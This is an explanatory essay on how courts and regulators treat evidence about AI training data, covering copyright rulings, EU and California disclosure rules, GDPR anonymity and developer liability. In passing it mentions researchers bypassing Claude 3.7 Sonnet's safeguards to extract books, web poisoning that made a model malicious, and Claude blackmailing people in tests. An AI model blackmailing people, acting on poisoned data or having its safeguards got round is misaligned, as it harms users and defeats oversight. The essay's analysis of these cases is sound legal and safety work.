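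Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California held that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A book qualified if it was in a pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded and met some formal conditions, regardless of whether Anthropic had trained a model on it or any model had memorized it.

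Keeping a file in a library falls short of presence in the sense used here, because the file may never enter a training run. The decisive evidence was a list of downloaded files. No test of the model could have replaced that list, because a model that reproduces a page could have learned it from the pirated file or from a scan of the purchased book.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), from the same district, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but he stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence about the market for their books. He thought other authors might win by showing that a model trained on books floods the market with competing ones. That argument depends on influence, because the authors would have to show that training on their books made the model better at writing competing books. Memorization mattered little, since Meta's expert couldn't get more than about 50 words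 of any plaintiff's book out of the Llama models. That result doesn't generalize to other authors' books, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books far better than others.

A federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), and Ross appealed. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court's main reason was that Ross planned to build a substitute for Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross had trained its search tool on questions that lawyers had written using Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The judge compared the questions with the headnotes one by one and found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. A search of Ross's data for exact copies might have missed many of them. Testing the tool's outputs for headnotes would not have revealed the copying, because the tool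 answered with passages from court opinions.

### A case without evidence of training

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, and it shows what happens when nobody proves presence. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, one of them reported in 2023 that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, it described a pool 25 meters long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic meters of water. None of this was in the article. (A full pool of that size would hold 1,875.)

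Like Company accused Google of training on its articles and of reproducing them in answers. In such a case, an adviser called an Advocate General may propose a solution before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on these articles, and therefore called the questions about training hypothetical. Szpunar also thought that training is not an "online use" of an article, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. Like Company had relied on that right rather than copyright. Before the opinion, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* questioned whether the dispute had much to do with training.

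The chatbot could have answered without having memorized the article, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it composes a reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An auditor testing what a model has memorized should therefore turn off its web access. Otherwise, the model may reproduce a text perfectly just by copying it from a web page.

Szpunar nevertheless discussed training for completeness, while reserving the right to refine some of these views later. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training on protected works generally lawful under an EU exception for text and data mining. Cornelißen (2026) describes two limits in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and they must respect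 machine-readable opt-outs. An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the court, whose judges had only begun deliberating when this one appeared.

Both limits, like the settlement in *Bartz*, depend on how the developer obtained a particular copy, which is hard to establish with nearly any test that works from a model's outputs. A marker planted in advance can help. Suppose a newspaper opts out on March 1 and that day replaces the random string in its pages with a new one. If a later model passes the rank test for the new string, its training data included pages published in that form after the opt-out. As with other canaries, the string would have to be on very many pages, and another site might have copied it.

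### What developers have to disclose

Few publishers planted markers in time, so most depend on what developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used. For text they scraped themselves, they list the crawlers they used, the collection period and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer domains. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

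California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets. They must state the data's sources or owners, its rough size, when it was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

Neither law requires a list of documents. If the first website appears in an EU summary, its owner learns that the developer scraped the site, but not whether the developer's filters removed the Vatican report. If the site is small, its absence from the list shows only that it was not among the largest sources. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to the EU summary when considering how publishers could check whether developers respect their opt-outs. This seems a weak check. A publisher who opted out in March needs to know when the crawler visited particular pages, but the summary gives only the period in which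 the developer collected its data. A listed domain is still a good reason to ask for the underlying logs.

### Whether the model contains a copy

Even if building the corpus was lawful, the model might itself be an unlawful copy of some of the works used to train it. A work's presence in the corpus isn't enough to establish this. Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have generally rejected the argument that a model infringes simply because a developer trained it on protected works. They add that no American court had yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results in the same month.

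The Munich case concerned lyrics by nine German songwriters. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would output the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that the court found unlawful copying both in the chatbot's answers and in the models, even if the weights stored the lyrics only as probabilities. The judges had compared the outputs with lyrics in the training data and concluded that the matches were too long to be coincidence.

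That reasoning meets the main requirements for proving memorization. The passages were long, simple prompts don't supply the words, and the lyrics were known to be in the corpus. It also didn't matter which website's copy the model had learned from, because a songwriter's rights cover the lyrics on every website. The Associated Press would have the same advantage over the first website in a dispute about the Vatican report.

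Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court drew broad conclusions about training from a selection of screenshots. Selecting only successful attempts exaggerates how often a model recites a song and gives no evidence about untested songs. But one long recitation from a simple prompt is enough to show that the model memorized that song. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes the more basic objection that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a text as a copy of it.

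GEMA also won most of its case against Suno, whose model generates songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its model's weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. This is a poor argument about any particular song, because 1% of ten million songs would still be 100,000. Suno had a better argument that the user was responsible for the resemblance, because GEMA had entered complete lyrics in its 338 prompts. Output from such prompts can't show that the model memorized the words, though it could still show that the model memorized the melody. The court held that a model memorizes a work when its weights take in at least part of the content and not only general patterns, even if the copy is inexact.

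The London ruling came a week before the one against OpenAI. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Proof of presence was therefore not enough, since British copyright law covers copying in Britain. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed, finding that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy" and don't store one (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

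The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The songwriters showed that they could get their lyrics out of the model. According to Tobitt, Getty argued that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If courts accepted that, a picture's presence in the training data could make the whole model unlawful without any evidence of memorization. The London judge described the weights as purely the product of patterns learned in training, but this is also true of the weights of a model that can reproduce a whole book.

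IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal this point. A successful appeal might have little practical effect on services that run a model abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brought the weights into the UK only in the downloadable version, while the web version ran on foreign servers. The ruling against OpenAI came from a court of first instance and doesn't bind other German courts.

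### How easily the work comes out

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take a practical view and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They call this the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley formerly represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Cooper led the extraction studies on books.)

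Under this approach, a model can memorize a text without containing a legal copy of it. For example, most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* was impractical to extract. But the same model reproduced *Harry Potter* from a prompt of a few words, which is about the most straightforward extraction possible.

Many cases will be harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced whole books only after researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward. A model's legal status could also change when somebody publishes a better extraction method, even though the weights stay the same. But the alternatives also have problems. If any measurable memorization counted, a model could contain unlawful copies of passages that will never appear in an output. Counting only actual outputs would let a company freely distribute a model that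 can reproduce a novel, provided nobody had yet prompted it to do so.

Whether a model is itself an infringing copy matters because an American court can order the destruction of infringing copies. If it is, the court could order the model destroyed, whereas an unlawful output might only require a better filter.

### Personal data

Unlike copyright, which protects the wording of a text, data protection law protects the person the text describes, so a model that paraphrases a medical record may be just as serious a problem as one that recites it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people and not to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a model trained on personal data largely depends on whether the model is itself anonymous.

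Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024. According to the Board, authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that somebody could reasonably be expected to use:

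- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, including by methods that only give probabilities
- that users could obtain such data through their queries, whether or not they meant to

The Board expects developers to document how they chose and filtered their data, how they trained the model, and how well it withstood known attacks, including extraction and membership inference. If a developer can't show an authority that it took effective measures, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. An outsider therefore can't show that a model is anonymous just by trying a few prompts and getting no personal data.

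This test is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect for copyright. Suppose that a model reveals a patient's diagnosis in one of every million answers to questions about the patient's town, and that users ask 10,000 such questions a day. Over a year, the model would reveal the diagnosis three or four times on average, with about a 97% chance of revealing it at least once, even though the record would not be straightforward to extract.

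A person's presence in the training data can also be private information. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on the records of its HIV patients, proof that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have HIV, even if the model reproduces none of its training data.

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the company relied, though there are exceptions, including for freedom of expression. When the right applies, the company has to delete the record from its stored data. Whether it must also change the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a method such as retraining. If the developer broke the law by using the data, the Board says authorities can order the developer to erase the data concerned or, where that isn't possible, the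 whole dataset or the model.

American regulators have ordered the deletion of models without asking what the models had memorized. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its use of customers' pictures for facial recognition. It had to delete both the pictures it had wrongly kept and the models it had developed with users' pictures. Under a remedy like this, the presence of the pictures in the training data is enough to require deletion, even if the company can show that the model memorized none of them.

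Erasing an item from the training data doesn't help when the damaging statement was never there. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details such as his home town. The model appears to have made the story up, in which case no document in the training data contains it. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which applies to the chatbot's output about Holmen regardless of where it came from.

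### Payment by contribution

The authors in *Bartz* were to receive about the same amount for every book. Many people would find it fairer to pay data owners according to how much their work contributed to the model, which would require measuring each work's influence.

In *Kadrey*, Meta argued that a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, which it considered indistinguishable from noise. That may well be true, but it is what one would expect if many books contain overlapping information, as with the ten documents that state the same fact. A payment rule based on leaving out one book at a time would then pay authors almost nothing for a collection that the developer needed.

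Shapley values avoid this by dividing the effect of the whole group among the contributors, but the result depends on what counts as a contributor. Suppose two publishers report the same fact, one on five pages and the other on one, and any of the six pages is enough to teach it to the model. Each publisher gets half the money if the publishers are the contributors, but the first gets five-sixths if the pages are. Counting pages would give publishers a reason to post the same story many times, and the developer a reason to remove the duplicates before calculating the payments.

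Paying publishers by influence also fits poorly with copyright, which doesn't protect facts. Szpunar takes the same view of the press publishers' right, whose purpose is not to give publishers a monopoly on the news. The Vatican report may have influenced a model mainly by teaching it facts about Benedict XVI. An influence score doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the wording, so publishers would be paid partly for facts that anyone may use for free. A legislature could still decide that this is good policy, but it would need a payment rule that works with noisy scores. Influence would be much easier to measure for groups, such as publishers or genres, than for individual articles.

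### Blame for what a model does

Holmen's complaint raises the broader question of whether a developer's responsibility for a model's behavior depends on tracing that behavior to data. Courts have mostly not required such tracing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had received wrong information about refunds from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, and nobody had to explain why the chatbot had got the rule wrong.

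Getty won part of its case in a similar way, because Stable Diffusion had produced some pictures with Getty's watermark, which infringed its trademark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the user who wrote the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training datasets. This reasoning rests on control over the data as a whole, so nobody has to identify which training pictures led to the watermarks. For chatbot answers that copy news articles, Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken suitable measures against it.

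The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A person who is harmed has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not what caused the defect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

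There are good reasons to hold developers responsible for harm even when nobody can tell which training data caused it. A carmaker has to pay for an accident caused by faulty brakes even if its engineers never find out what went wrong at the factory. A developer chooses the data, tests the model and decides whether to release it, and can usually do more than anyone else to prevent harm. If victims had to trace a harmful answer to particular documents, developers that kept poor records would be the safest from lawsuits, and most victims would lose because they have no access to the corpus and the available tracing methods often disagree.

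The case for tracing is strongest where liability depends on fault. A developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code after others had published the risk is more blameworthy than one whose model became malicious because an outsider had put 250 poisoned documents on the web. It is also more blameworthy than a company that bought lists of numbers as training data without knowing that they would pass on another model's preferences. Several companies may share responsibility when one trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells the product. To decide which should bear the cost, a court may need to know which stage of training produced the behavior.

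Tracing a model's behavior to its training data doesn't by itself show who is to blame. If stories about evil machines did make Claude more likely to blackmail people in tests, their authors are part of the cause, but they did nothing wrong by writing science fiction. Blame also depends on what a person knew and could have prevented, and on whether they had a duty to act.

Tracing harmful behavior to training data seems unnecessary for compensation. It matters when a court has to judge whether a developer was careless or divide the cost between companies, and when engineers want to prevent the same behavior in the next model. In the table, "common substitute" means evidence that people often offer even though it doesn't answer the question.

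| Question | Claim it turns on | Adequate evidence | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy this work for its corpus? | Presence | Download and training records, a search of the corpus, or a planted marker | A high membership score |
| Did it use a pirated copy, or ignore an opt-out? | Presence of one particular copy | Dated crawl and download logs, or a marker unique to that copy | A recitation of the text |
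| Does the model contain a copy of the work? | Memorization | Long passages extracted with prompts that don't reveal them, with the number of attempts | Proof that the work was in the corpus |
| Is the model anonymous? | Memorization, and sometimes presence | The developer's documentation and the results of extraction and membership attacks | A few prompts that return nothing |
| Has the developer erased a person's record? | Presence in stored data, and memorization | Deletion records, a verified unlearning process, and tests on that record | A chatbot that refuses to answer |
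| How much did an owner's data contribute? | Influence | Retraining without groups of data, and a stated rule for dividing the effect | Influence scores for single documents |
| Must the developer compensate a victim? | Usually none of the three | Proof of the defect or wrongful conduct, the harm, and the link between them | A disturbing document found in the corpus |
| Who was at fault for the behavior? | Influence | Controlled retraining, with records of what each company knew and did | A plausible story about where the behavior came from |
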